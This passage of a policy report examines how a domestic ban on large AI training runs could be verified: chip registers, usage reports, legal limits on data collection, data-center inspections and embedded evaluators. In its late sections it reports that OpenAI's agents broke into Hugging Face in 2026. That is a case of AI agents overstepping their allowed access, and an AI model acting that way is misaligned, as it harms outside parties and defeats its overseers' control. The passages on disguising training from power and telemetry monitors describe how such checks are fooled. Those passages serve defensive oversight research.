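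Shell companies are a harder problem, because everything on their forms may be correct except the name of the person in charge. Investigations can also be slow. Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer, faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce agents spent months investigating before the case moved to the Justice Department in late 2025, and the Commerce Department did not add the company to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed firms, until November 23, 2026 (Lau and colleagues give the chronology). A register should record the people who ultimately own and control each registrant, and the regulator should approve a new owner before the chips change hands. The regulator can also compare addresses, bank accounts and technicians across companies, since seemingly unrelated firms that share them may be connected.

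Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman's case against the act, warns that tighter American rules will push foreign buyers toward chips from outside the American supply chain. It says that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts Huawei's capacity at only 200,000 a year, which appears to be out of date. The warning is a serious objection to tracking exports, but it has less force against a domestic register, which can cover every chip above a given speed or memory no matter who made it. Huawei has no duty to send an American regulator its sales records, so the importer would have to supply the serial numbers and the regulator would lose one of its two independent reports.

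Finally, a complete register would be worth stealing. Thieves could use it to find small, portable chips worth tens of thousands of dollars each, and a hostile state could use it to choose buildings to spy on or sabotage. The added danger is small for the largest sites, since Epoch AI already publishes a map of many of them, but greater for a company with 40 chips in an office basement.

The regulator can limit the damage from a leak by keeping addresses and serial numbers in separate databases and giving most staff access to only one. It could also replace each serial number with a code computed using a secret key. The same chip would always produce the same code, so officials could still notice when two sites claimed it, but a thief without the key would learn little from the list. The key is necessary because serial numbers follow patterns, and without it a thief could compute the code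 for every possible number. Inspectors would still need the real addresses, so anyone who corrupted an inspector could get some of them.

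## What operators and cloud providers report, and what customers keep private

A chip register does not show what the chips compute, so a regulator also needs reports on their use and a way to check those reports. Billing records and power readings allow a rough check and disclose little about a customer's data. A full record of the training allows a much better check, but it contains the developer's most valuable secrets, and the US Constitution may protect some of those secrets from routine inspection.

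### Comparing declared work with chip-hours

A usage report for a training ban would need at least these entries:

- the number and type of chips in use, with their register numbers;
- the number of chips assigned to each large job, and when it started and stopped;
- the customer, and whoever controls the customer;
- the declared purpose, such as training, fine-tuning, inference or scientific computing;
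- for training, the total FLOP, including any earlier run that the job continues.

Without the last clause, a developer could split one long run into several short ones and report each as a new model.

Cloud providers already hold much of this information. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they record chip types, chip-hours, network layout, power draw and bandwidth for uses such as billing and fraud detection. They would have to ask customers for a workload's purpose and its total FLOP. A company that trains on its own chips has no customer to bill, so the law would have to require it to keep equivalent logs.

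The simplest check is arithmetic. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. At the 10^15 FLOP per second that Scher and colleagues assume, an H100 performs 3.6×10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 278,000 chip-hours. Suppose an operator with 2,000 H100s reports on a 30-day month, in which its chips had 1.44 million hours available:

| Declared use | Chip-hours | Declared FLOP | FLOP possible in that time |
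|---|---|---|---|
| Inference for customers | 1,000,000 | None given | 3.6×10^24 |
| One fine-tuning job | 100,000 | 9×10^21 | 3.6×10^23 |
| Idle or under repair | 300,000 | 0 | 1.1×10^24 |
| Missing from the report | 40,000 | None given | 1.4×10^23 |

The 40,000 missing chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run, so the regulator might accept a corrected report. The fine-tuning job is more suspicious because the declared figures imply that its chips worked at 2.5% of the expected speed. The software may have been very inefficient, but chips working normally would have performed 3.6×10^23 FLOP in the same time, well over the 10^23 limit on post-training in MIRI's draft. The idle time also needs checking, because it is long enough to hide a complete prohibited run. Power records can help, since an idle chip draws far less electricity than a busy one.

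The million chip-hours of inference would be enough for three prohibited runs, so the regulator needs evidence beyond arithmetic that the chips were serving customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this method compute accounting. The operator verifies as many chip-hours as it can, then shows that the remainder is too small for a violation. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again later, which makes the chips do more work than the training strictly requires. This complicates the accounting, because an operator could blame recomputation for chip-hours it spent on something else.

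### What Washington asked for in 2023 and 2024

The United States came close to requiring regular reports of this kind, though with less detail. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Developers had to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, along with their cybersecurity and risk management practices. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them.

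In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making this a quarterly requirement. A company would notify the department if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 FLOP, planned one within six months, or held a cluster above the size threshold. The department would then send questions about the training, the security of the weights and safety test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Advance notice of a run would be very useful under a ban. But the proposal would not have required companies to account for all their chip-hours, so a company could have omitted a run without leaving a visible gap in its figures.

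A separate proposal in January 2024 concerned cloud customers. It drew partly on an order from the last days of Donald Trump's first term, which told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. Biden's order added a requirement that providers report some of those customers' AI training. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), the report would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses.

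This proposal covered only foreign customers, so it would miss domestic customers who violated a training ban. The duty to report also depended partly on whether a model could help with malicious cyber activity, which the proposal took to include misinformation and social engineering. That is hard for a cloud provider to judge, because it can count a customer's chip-hours but has little basis for predicting what an unfinished model will be able to do.

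Neither proposal had become a final rule by January 20, 2025, when Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order. The revocation removed the order that the quarterly reports were meant to carry out and the basis for the cloud proposal's AI reporting. Trump's own earlier order on identity checks remained in effect, so the department kept some authority to identify foreign cloud customers.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that Biden's order at least showed that compute reporting is administratively workable, but concedes that nobody tested whether the reports were accurate. The conclusion about workability is fair for the few companies with 100,000-chip clusters, but it is little evidence that a reporting duty starting at 16 chips would work. The lack of testing matters more under a ban, because a company that breaks the law has a strong reason to lie.

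### Recognizing training by its power and network use

Training and inference use the same arithmetic but in different patterns. In each training step, the chips run data forward through the model, work backward to calculate how each weight should change, and then update the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass. In a large cluster the chips then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no backward pass or weight update, and customers' requests arrive irregularly.

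Training a model also produces different network traffic from serving one. Chips that train together exchange large amounts of data at every step, while chips running a chatbot mostly send out text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore proposes dividing a data center into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The groups could serve text but could not efficiently train one model together. The regulator would not need to interpret any signals, but the limits would also hamper legitimate services that send images or video.

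If operators keep ordinary networks, software can classify the chips' work from measurements. Classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings. The largest test against people trying to hide training is *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), which read nine counters built into Nvidia chips once a second. The counters measure activity such as power, temperature, memory use and data transfer, and reveal nothing directly about code or data. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy over 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip.

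The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of other work, so at scale its wrong flags could outnumber its correct ones. If 1,000 of a provider's 100,000 chips were training, it would correctly flag about 990 of them and wrongly flag about 3,000 others. The classifier did better on jobs that ran on several chips at once, which matter most for a ban. It detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training among them.

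Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier on 20 families of disguise, such as slowing the chips, imitating cryptocurrency mining and mixing training with inference, without first showing it examples of the family being tested. Accuracy averaged 92% but fell to 43% in the worst case. The workload in that case trained only a small add-on to the model's weights, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and hid the updates among ordinary inference. LoRA can modify an existing model but is a poor way to train a large one from scratch, so this failure is a bigger problem for enforcing a limit on post-training than for enforcing a limit on new models.

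The operator's own software reads the counters, which is a more basic weakness. A cloud provider can use them to monitor its tenants, but a company that owns its chips could send the regulator old readings recorded during inference. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) looks for timing and memory signals that do not depend on trusted firmware. Alternatively, the regulator could use its own measuring instrument.

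Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in their classifier's training data. Training was recognizable because the weight update draws noticeably less power than the rest of the step. LoRA mixed with inference was again the hardest case, with a detection rate of 48–88%. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power raised that rate to at least 98%. Their four methods of disguising training slowed it by 28–69%. With those slowdowns, a prohibited run that takes 2,000 H100s six days would take between eight and nineteen days.

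Both classifiers try to recognize prohibited work. It may be easier to record what permitted work looks like and flag everything else, which is the approach of Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. On one H200 running a small model, this method flagged at least 99.9% of the recordings that contained training, including disguised training. It also caught all 188 episodes that Kimpson hid within declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. (A single alarm is thin evidence for a rate, but at that rate a site with 2,000 chips would produce about 230 false alarms an hour.)

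The reference recording is the weak point because the regulator has to make it on the operator's chips, and an operator that secretly trains during the recording can teach the detector to accept training. Adding 18 short stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm threshold reduced detection of one disguise to zero. The detector still raised no alarms during permitted work and caught undisguised training, so an obvious test would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors would need to read the code while they made the recording.

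A meter on a building's power supply would be much simpler than a probe on every chip, which is expensive and intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, estimate that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise they found varies the amount of work in each step. It prevented detection in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small trials, the disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing to train an equally good model.

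These results come from simulated power data, so they are less reliable than the measurements on real chips. The meter also works by detecting a regular rhythm, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that cyclical work other than training triggers it.

None of these methods measures total FLOP or shows whether a run is authorized. They are most useful for checking the million inference hours in the example above. If they confirm that all but 100,000 of those hours were inference, the remainder is too small for a prohibited run, unless the operator combined it with hours from another month or another site. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a company wrongly flagged by a detector may not want to reveal its real work to clear its name.

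### Re-running parts of a training run

The most detailed way for a developer to prove what it did is to keep a training transcript. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes what it would contain:

- the settings of the run, including the random seed (the number that determines every "random" choice the software makes);
- the training data, in the order the model received it;
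- copies of the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints.

Repeating the whole run to check the transcript would cost as much as the original training. The verifier instead picks a checkpoint at random, trains from there on the listed data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If a fraction f of the segments are false and the verifier re-runs n of them, the chance of testing at least one false segment is:

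P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of the segments in a training transcript are false, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. For a run just below the 10^24 FLOP limit, repeating 1% of the work would take about 2,800 H100-hours, or a week on 16 chips. The developer must commit to the transcript before it learns which segments the verifier will choose, for example by filing a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint during training.

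*Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates two things the verifier has to establish: that the declared work really produces the declared result, and that there is no practical way to write a transcript of that work without doing it. Otherwise, a dishonest developer might join segments from several real runs and present them as one. Even a flawless transcript describes only the declared run, so the regulator still has to account for the other chip-hours to rule out a secret one.

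Re-running the training may not reproduce exactly the same weights, because computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and different chips add in different orders. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) shows that two models trained with the same data order and seed can end up with different weights on different kinds of GPU. A verifier therefore has to accept small mismatches, and researchers have exploited this tolerance to forge an earlier kind of transcript.

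One approach is to remove the differences between honest runs of the same training. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model of about a billion parameters whose every training step gives exactly the same result on several kinds of processor. Its makers published the data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and anyone can repeat any step on an ordinary computer. However, the main calculations run several times slower than usual. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as hard to deploy in heavily optimized training, and instead measures how much honest runs differ and uses that to set how large a difference to allow.

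In *PoTS* (2025), an auditor follows a language model's training as it happens and can check a step in a third of the time the step took. The method is designed to catch insiders who tamper with the data, but a regulator could use the same access to confirm that a run matches what the developer declared. *Training Witnesses* (2026) links signed records into a chain, where each record must start with the weights that ended the previous one.

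In principle, a developer could keep its data private by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation followed certain rules without revealing the inputs. But *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) confirms that these proofs still take a lot of computation to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the proving time for models of up to 13 billion parameters by timing separate operations on artificial data and adding up the results, which falls far short of proving a complete training run.

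A regulator could thus require transcripts today and store the fingerprints, but it could not yet check a frontier-scale run both cheaply and privately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that record-keeping is less than a year away and reliable private re-running at least two years away. The paper focuses mainly on rival states, which would need a data center that both sides trust. A domestic regulator has an easier task because it can send staff to re-run segments on an isolated machine at the developer's site.

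### Metadata and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Lu, writing as a Stanford law student, argues that compute monitoring could violate it if officials forcibly access encrypted customer data. But Lu accepts that officials can probably collect metadata, such as how much computing a customer bought and when.

The bank-records cases support that distinction. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules that required banks to keep records of customers' transactions and report cash transactions above $10,000. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), it held that a depositor had no protected expectation of privacy in his bank's records of his account. Under this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business.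 A cloud provider has to count chip-hours to bill its customers, so its records closely resemble a bank's.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited *Miller* by holding that police generally need a warrant for a phone company's records of where a customer's phone has been, because the records reveal so much about a person's life and the phone creates them automatically. The Court left *Miller* in place for ordinary business records. A company's monthly chip-hours don't reveal anyone's private life, so *Carpenter* should be little obstacle to collecting them.

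The legal status of detailed power readings is less certain. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that an Illinois city's smart meters conducted a search by recording each home's electricity use every 15 minutes. The court allowed the practice because the city was not looking for crimes, but warned that more frequent readings might change the answer. The power meter that Kimpson and colleagues propose would take 1,800 readings every 15 minutes, for a regulator that enforces a ban. A court might well accept this because data centers have weaker privacy rights than homes, but the case shows that collecting data can be a search even if the data is called "metadata".

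Very detailed readings of a chip's physical signals can also reveal some of the content that encryption is supposed to hide. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used such signals to recover the design and weights of AI models. A sensible rule would have the readings processed on site and only the classifier's hourly result sent to the regulator, with the raw signal available if that result is disputed.

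The bank cases also leave the provider with rights of its own. In 2019 a federal judge in New York temporarily blocked a city law that required Airbnb and a competitor to hand over monthly data on every short-term rental, including the hosts' names and addresses. The judge found that the platforms had a protected interest in their own customer records, even if the hosts might have had no claim under *Miller*. She also found that the city was demanding those records on a vast scale without suspecting any particular host. The decision relied on *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), in which the Supreme Court required that hotels have a chance to contest demands for their guest registers. The city later settled for a narrower law.

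A cloud provider could bring the same challenge against a rule that demanded every customer's records. The rule upheld in *Shultz* had a $10,000 threshold, and two of the justices who supported it warned that a significant extension would raise difficult constitutional questions. A usage report could have a threshold in chip-hours, but a low one would cover many small firms that only run chatbots. At 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins in MIRI's draft, the threshold would be about 2,800 H100-hours, which a customer renting four H100s around the clock would exceed every month. If the threshold were a tenth of the prohibited amount, a customer would have to rent about 39 H100s around the clock to reach it in a month.

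*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the legal limit, without looking at code or data. A customer could still split a job among several providers, so the regulator would have to combine their totals.

The Airbnb ruling helps customers only if their provider is willing to sue. *Curing Administrative Search Decay* (Hans 2018) criticizes the law because only the business that holds information about individuals can object when the government collects it. A provider with large government contracts may prefer to comply. Congress could fix this by giving customers the right to challenge a demand themselves, as it did for bank customers in 1978, two years after *Miller*.

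### Encrypted content and compelled decryption

Customers' content deserves stronger protection, and the provider often could not hand it over. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers control their own encryption keys. They also sell confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide data from the cloud company even while the chips process it. Lu compares this to putting papers in a locked container and argues that the customer can reasonably expect privacy. The legal scholar Orin Kerr took the opposite view in 2001, comparing encryption to writing in a language the police can't read. No court has settled the question for cloud computing, although *Carpenter* and similar decisions favor Lu's view.

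The other question is whether the provider is acting for the government. The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a company that examines customers' files for its own reasons. Several federal appeals courts have allowed internet companies to scan for images of child abuse on that basis, even though the law requires them to report what they find. But a law that required the scanning could make the company a government agent. Lu thinks the 2024 cloud proposal was safe because it covered only training that the provider already knew about. A ban that made providers run a classifier on every job would be easier to challenge, and its best defense would be that the classifier never reads the content.

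Lu's second argument rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts usually let the government require companies to disclose plain facts, such as the size and date of a job. They may be stricter if a provider has to judge whether a customer's model could be dangerous, as the 2024 proposal would have required. A ban with a FLOP limit mostly avoids this problem, because the provider reports a number and leaves the judgment to the regulator.

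Lu also argues that ordering a provider to write decryption software would be compelled speech. Courts have treated some computer code as expression, and the cloud companies have publicly promised not to build back doors. Apple made a similar argument in 2016 when the FBI wanted it to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way and the court never ruled.

This is the weaker of Lu's two arguments. Courts also recognize that some code is purely functional, and if a public promise were enough to turn a product feature into speech, companies could resist much ordinary safety regulation. The practical case against a back door is stronger, because a back door would weaken security for every customer to catch a few, and anyone planning an illegal run could add another layer of encryption.

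The regulator can enforce a training ban by collecting metadata from all large operators and requiring transcripts only from developers that apply for permission to train. Applicants would know the terms in advance and could hand over the records themselves, so the cloud provider would not have to decrypt anything. If the metadata suggested an unauthorized run, investigators could ask a judge for a warrant against that customer.

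### Trade secrets and the protection of filed reports

Even the metadata is commercially valuable. A competitor that saw a laboratory's chip-hours could estimate the size and completion date of its next model. A leaked transcript would do far more damage because it includes the model's weights and training data. The regulator should check transcripts at the developer's site and keep only the fingerprints and the result.

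Existing law gives filed reports considerable protection. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from public requests. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential if the company normally keeps it private, at least where the government has promised privacy. The company doesn't have to prove that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information without legal authority. If the government promises by statute to keep a trade secret confidential and then reveals it, the owner may also be entitled to compensation under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

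These laws mainly control disclosure to outsiders. A chip statute should also control what officials do with the reports. It must permit enforcement, unlike the law that would protect the EIA's energy survey, but it could let the regulator and prosecutors use the reports only to pursue violations of the ban. It could also bar them from passing the data to other officials, such as those handling tax or immigration.

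Officials can also expose private data by mistake. Hans recounts how New York's taxi regulator released trip records in 2014 after disguising the identifying numbers of cabs and drivers. A computer scientist reversed the disguise, and a student then matched cabs in photographs of celebrities to individual trips. Usage reports could identify customers in a similar way. If a regulator published anonymous monthly totals for each customer, anyone who knew when a laboratory had released its last few models could probably work out which totals were the laboratory's.

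## What inspectors do inside a data center

Registers and usage reports contain only what operators choose to declare, so inspectors have to visit the data center and compare the paperwork with the machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection "currently deployable", its highest rating for readiness. Inspections require staff and a right of entry but no new technology. However, inspectors may be at a site for only a few days a year, and 10,000 H100s can complete a prohibited run in 28 hours. A good inspection therefore has to cover the site's records as well as its hardware, because a run could start and finish between visits.

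### From the gate to the final report

Suppose an operator has declared 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers of eight chips each. A week's notice of an inspection would let the operator arrange escorts and put the right technicians on duty, but it would also let a dishonest operator borrow chips from another site or finish an illegal run before anyone arrives. The regulator should therefore make some routine visits unannounced and give no more than a few hours' notice of a challenge inspection.

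Inspectors enter with a warrant where the law requires one. They ask the operator to stop all deliveries and removals until they finish counting the chips. One inspector stays at the loading dock. Another immediately copies the list of running jobs and the network settings, because an engineer could change both remotely within minutes.

The team then compares the floor plan with the building to find any rooms missing from the plan, and checks the plan against the electrical records. The declared servers should draw about 12.5 megawatts. If the records show 15.5 megawatts going to the computer halls, the unexplained 3 megawatts could run another 2,400 H100s. The inspectors then follow the circuits to see what is using the power. They also need the fuel and output records of any on-site generators, because the utility's meter doesn't measure that electricity.

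Next, the inspectors walk the aisles and count every server. The count catches missing servers but not empty ones, so they also open a random sample and read the chips' serial numbers. A cryptographic identity check could cover all 10,000 chips electronically, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that it is unclear how well an H100's private key is protected. The inspectors therefore still need to open some servers.

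Inspectors check the network by following the cables from a sample of servers to the switches and comparing what they find with the registered layout. An undeclared fiber line could make the site part of a larger cluster. Inspectors also ask the operator for the job logs of randomly chosen chips at randomly chosen hours from the past quarter.

Before leaving, inspectors put numbered seals on server cases and network cabinets so that on the next visit they can focus on the servers with broken seals. A seal can't stop anyone from opening a server, but it makes secret tampering harder. Technicians regularly open servers to replace failed parts, so the operator needs spare seals and a log of every seal it breaks. The regulator might also install cameras.

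The inspectors give the operator a draft report at the end of the visit, so that it can correct simple mistakes before they leave. The report should list the discrepancies, the checks that revealed them and anything the operator refused to show. If the operator can't explain a discrepancy by a fixed deadline, the regulator orders a full recount and inspects the company's other sites without warning.

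### How many chips to check

Opening all 1,250 servers would take a long time and interrupt a lot of legitimate work, so inspectors need to know how small a sample will do. Let N be the number of chips declared, d the number that are missing or replaced with dummies, and b the accepted chance of missing them all. If the inspectors choose n chips at random, each false entry has a chance of about 1 − n/N of escaping the sample. All d escape with a chance of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives a formula that nuclear inspectors also use:

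n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

If inspectors accept a 5% chance of missing every false declaration among 10,000 declared chips, the formula gives these sample sizes. The last column shows how long a prohibited training run would take on the missing chips if someone networked them elsewhere.

| False chips | Chips to check | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60 | 23 days |
| 130 | 230 | 89 days |
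| 50 | 580 | 8 months |
| 16 | 1,700 | 2 years |
| 1 | 9,500 | 32 years |

The regulator has to choose d, the number of missing chips an inspection should detect, and can base it on the time between visits. If inspectors come every 90 days, about 130 missing chips could finish a prohibited run before the next visit, so inspectors should check at least 230 chips each time. They would have to check more at a bigger site, for example about 2,300 chips to detect 130 missing from 100,000.

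The formula assumes that every declared chip is equally likely to be sampled. Inspectors must therefore select chips at random from the register after they arrive, and check them before anyone can swap them. If the operator can exclude a rack by claiming it is under repair, it can put all its dummy chips there, and the formula no longer applies.

Inspectors should select chips from the register and then locate them, because picking chips only from the floor wouldn't reveal missing ones. They should also pick some servers from the floor and look them up in the register to find undeclared chips.

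Inspectors should apply the formula to servers rather than to individual chips, because an operator that diverts chips will probably take whole servers. If the 500 false chips are concentrated in about 63 of the 1,250 servers, the inspectors need to open nearly 60 servers. Opening only eight would give them 64 chips to check, enough to satisfy the formula if it were applied to chips, but they would miss all 500 false ones two times out of three.

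The formula assumes that inspectors recognize every false chip they check. If a copied label fools them half the time, they need to check twice as many chips.

### What the chips did before the inspectors came

The main limitation of a count is that it doesn't show how the chips were used, however large the sample. A chip that is in its rack today, with the right serial number and an unbroken seal, may have been used for prohibited training yesterday.

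The cheapest way for inspectors to check how chips were used in the past is to examine the operator's retained logs. Over 90 days, 10,000 chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours. A prohibited run takes about 278,000 of them, or 1.3%, so a random sample of about 230 chip-hours has a 95% chance of including at least one from the run. The operator will have disguised that hour as permitted work, so inspectors have to compare the log with other records, such as power readings, network switch traffic and customers' bills. The operator should also send the regulator a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, so that it can't rewrite them without being detected when it hears of a visit. It could still falsify the logs before sending each fingerprint, but it would have to keep them consistent with the other records every day.

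Slow links between small groups of chips make some prohibited training impractical, and inspectors can verify that the links are slow by examining the cables and switches. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers such network limits one of the most effective methods if governments need verification soon. But its example of 128 chips per group is too large for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because 128 H100s could reach that limit on their own in 90 days. Groups of 16 would need two years to reach it, but they would make it harder to offer the largest models to customers.

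Continuous monitoring covers the time between visits. Inspectors could install their own cameras, pointed at the chips and cables, and require everything that enters or leaves to pass through monitored doors. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to similar monitoring of missile factories in their arms control treaties. Cameras can show that someone has removed a server or reconnected a cable, but an ordinary camera can't tell whether a chip is training a model or answering queries. The regulator needs power measurements or a way to examine the chips' computations to determine that.

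Re-running sampled work from a training transcript gives the strongest evidence about past computing but is the least ready of these methods. Inspectors could instead read the operator's code, which requires no new technology but exposes far more of the company's secrets. A regulator may therefore have to choose between accepting intrusive inspections now and waiting for a method that protects those secrets better.

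The two most detailed feasibility studies broadly agree about which methods are ready:

| Method | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting sites and counting chips | High, under 1 year | Currently deployable |
| Keeping logs | High, under 1 year | Currently deployable for cloud billing records |
| Limiting networks with external equipment | High, under 1 year | Near-term |
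| Monitoring doors and perimeters | High, under 2 years | Not rated separately |
| Recognizing work from power and other readings | High, under 2 years, if inspectors first see the code | Near-term where operators may cheat |
| Re-running sampled work | Medium, 1–5 years | Requires R&D |
| Metering or restricting work with secure hardware | Medium, 2–5 years | Requires R&D |

In the first study, "high" means its authors know of no major technical hurdle, and "medium" means some innovation is necessary. The times cover design and introduction, but they assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. The authors have low confidence in most of the estimates. In the second study, "near-term" methods need engineering work but no fundamental research, while those that require R&D have no working prototype.

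Even with the separate parts ready, an inspectorate may not be able to catch a determined cheat. The second study cites a framework for AI audits whose highest level combines short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. According to the framework, that level is not yet technically or organizationally feasible. A national regulator could reasonably start with counts, logs, cable checks and cameras.

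### Keeping the operator's secrets

Inspectors can do most of this work without seeing anything stored on the chips. They can read serial numbers without a copy of the model weights, and they can check job logs that identify customers only by a code. They would ask for a customer's name only if an entry looked suspicious.

Arms control has a practice called managed access, in which the inspected party may hide sensitive things as long as it tries to answer the inspectors' question another way. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a site can cover equipment and log off its computers. A data center could similarly switch off its screens and cover customers' names on the racks. If the operator considers one hall too sensitive for a full tour, it could let the inspectors choose ten racks there at random. The inspectors must choose the servers themselves, even if the operator limits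 what they can see of each one.

The operator also has to trust the inspectors, who should pass background checks, own no shares in AI companies and wait before taking a job with one. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI similarly feared that outside evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, and negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring them from working at two laboratories at once. A regulator could also have its inspectors escorted, but a small inspectorate can't assign separate inspectors to each company, so it would have to limit what inspectors take away with them.

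The operator may fear that the inspectors' measuring device contains a hidden recorder, while the inspectors may fear that the operator's device gives false readings. One solution is for the regulator to bring several identical devices and let the operator choose some at random to take apart. The inspectors then use the others and leave them behind. For permanently installed devices, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes proposals to use open-source security processors, whose designs anyone can examine.

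Floor plans need protection because they would help a thief or saboteur. Inspectors could consult the detailed plan on site, lock it in a sealed safe there, and take away only a digital fingerprint. On the next visit, they could use the fingerprint to check whether anyone had altered the plan.

### Periodic visits and resident inspectors

Periodic visits let a small staff cover many sites, but the operator can behave differently between visits. A resident inspector, who works at one site every day, can watch deliveries, examine broken seals and pick a few servers at random to check each morning. Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, because they think robust checks on chip use probably require it. They expect that better controls inside the chips will later reduce the need for inspections.

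Resident inspectors may become reluctant to accuse the operator's staff after working alongside them for years, so the regulator should rotate residents and send other inspectors to repeat some of their checks. A sensible division would put residents at the few largest sites, where a prohibited run takes only hours or days, and send visiting teams to the rest.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model just before release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An inspector who visits a data center after a training run has the same disadvantage.

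### The embedded evaluators of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators, an arrangement close to resident inspection, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, follow models through training and speak directly to staff. It also acknowledges that there were still no standards for their access or reports, and no settled way to fund the evaluators.

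Anthropic has begun to carry out its promise. In October it gave company computers, office space and access to internal systems to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish without prior approval, but Anthropic can redact material such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture.

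A METR report on Anthropic followed on November 5, but Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the work had begun well before the promise and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The report is still a useful example of redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose how much they depended on that evidence. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

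OpenAI has moved more cautiously. It announced agreements with four organizations on November 16:

- Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months, to study whether models try to undermine their developers' controls.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests of its models.
- Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

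Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo gave no start date.

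Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organizations but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. That seems right, since an ordinary employee doesn't need the company's approval to question a colleague. Mowshowitz also quotes Apollo as saying that it can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal.

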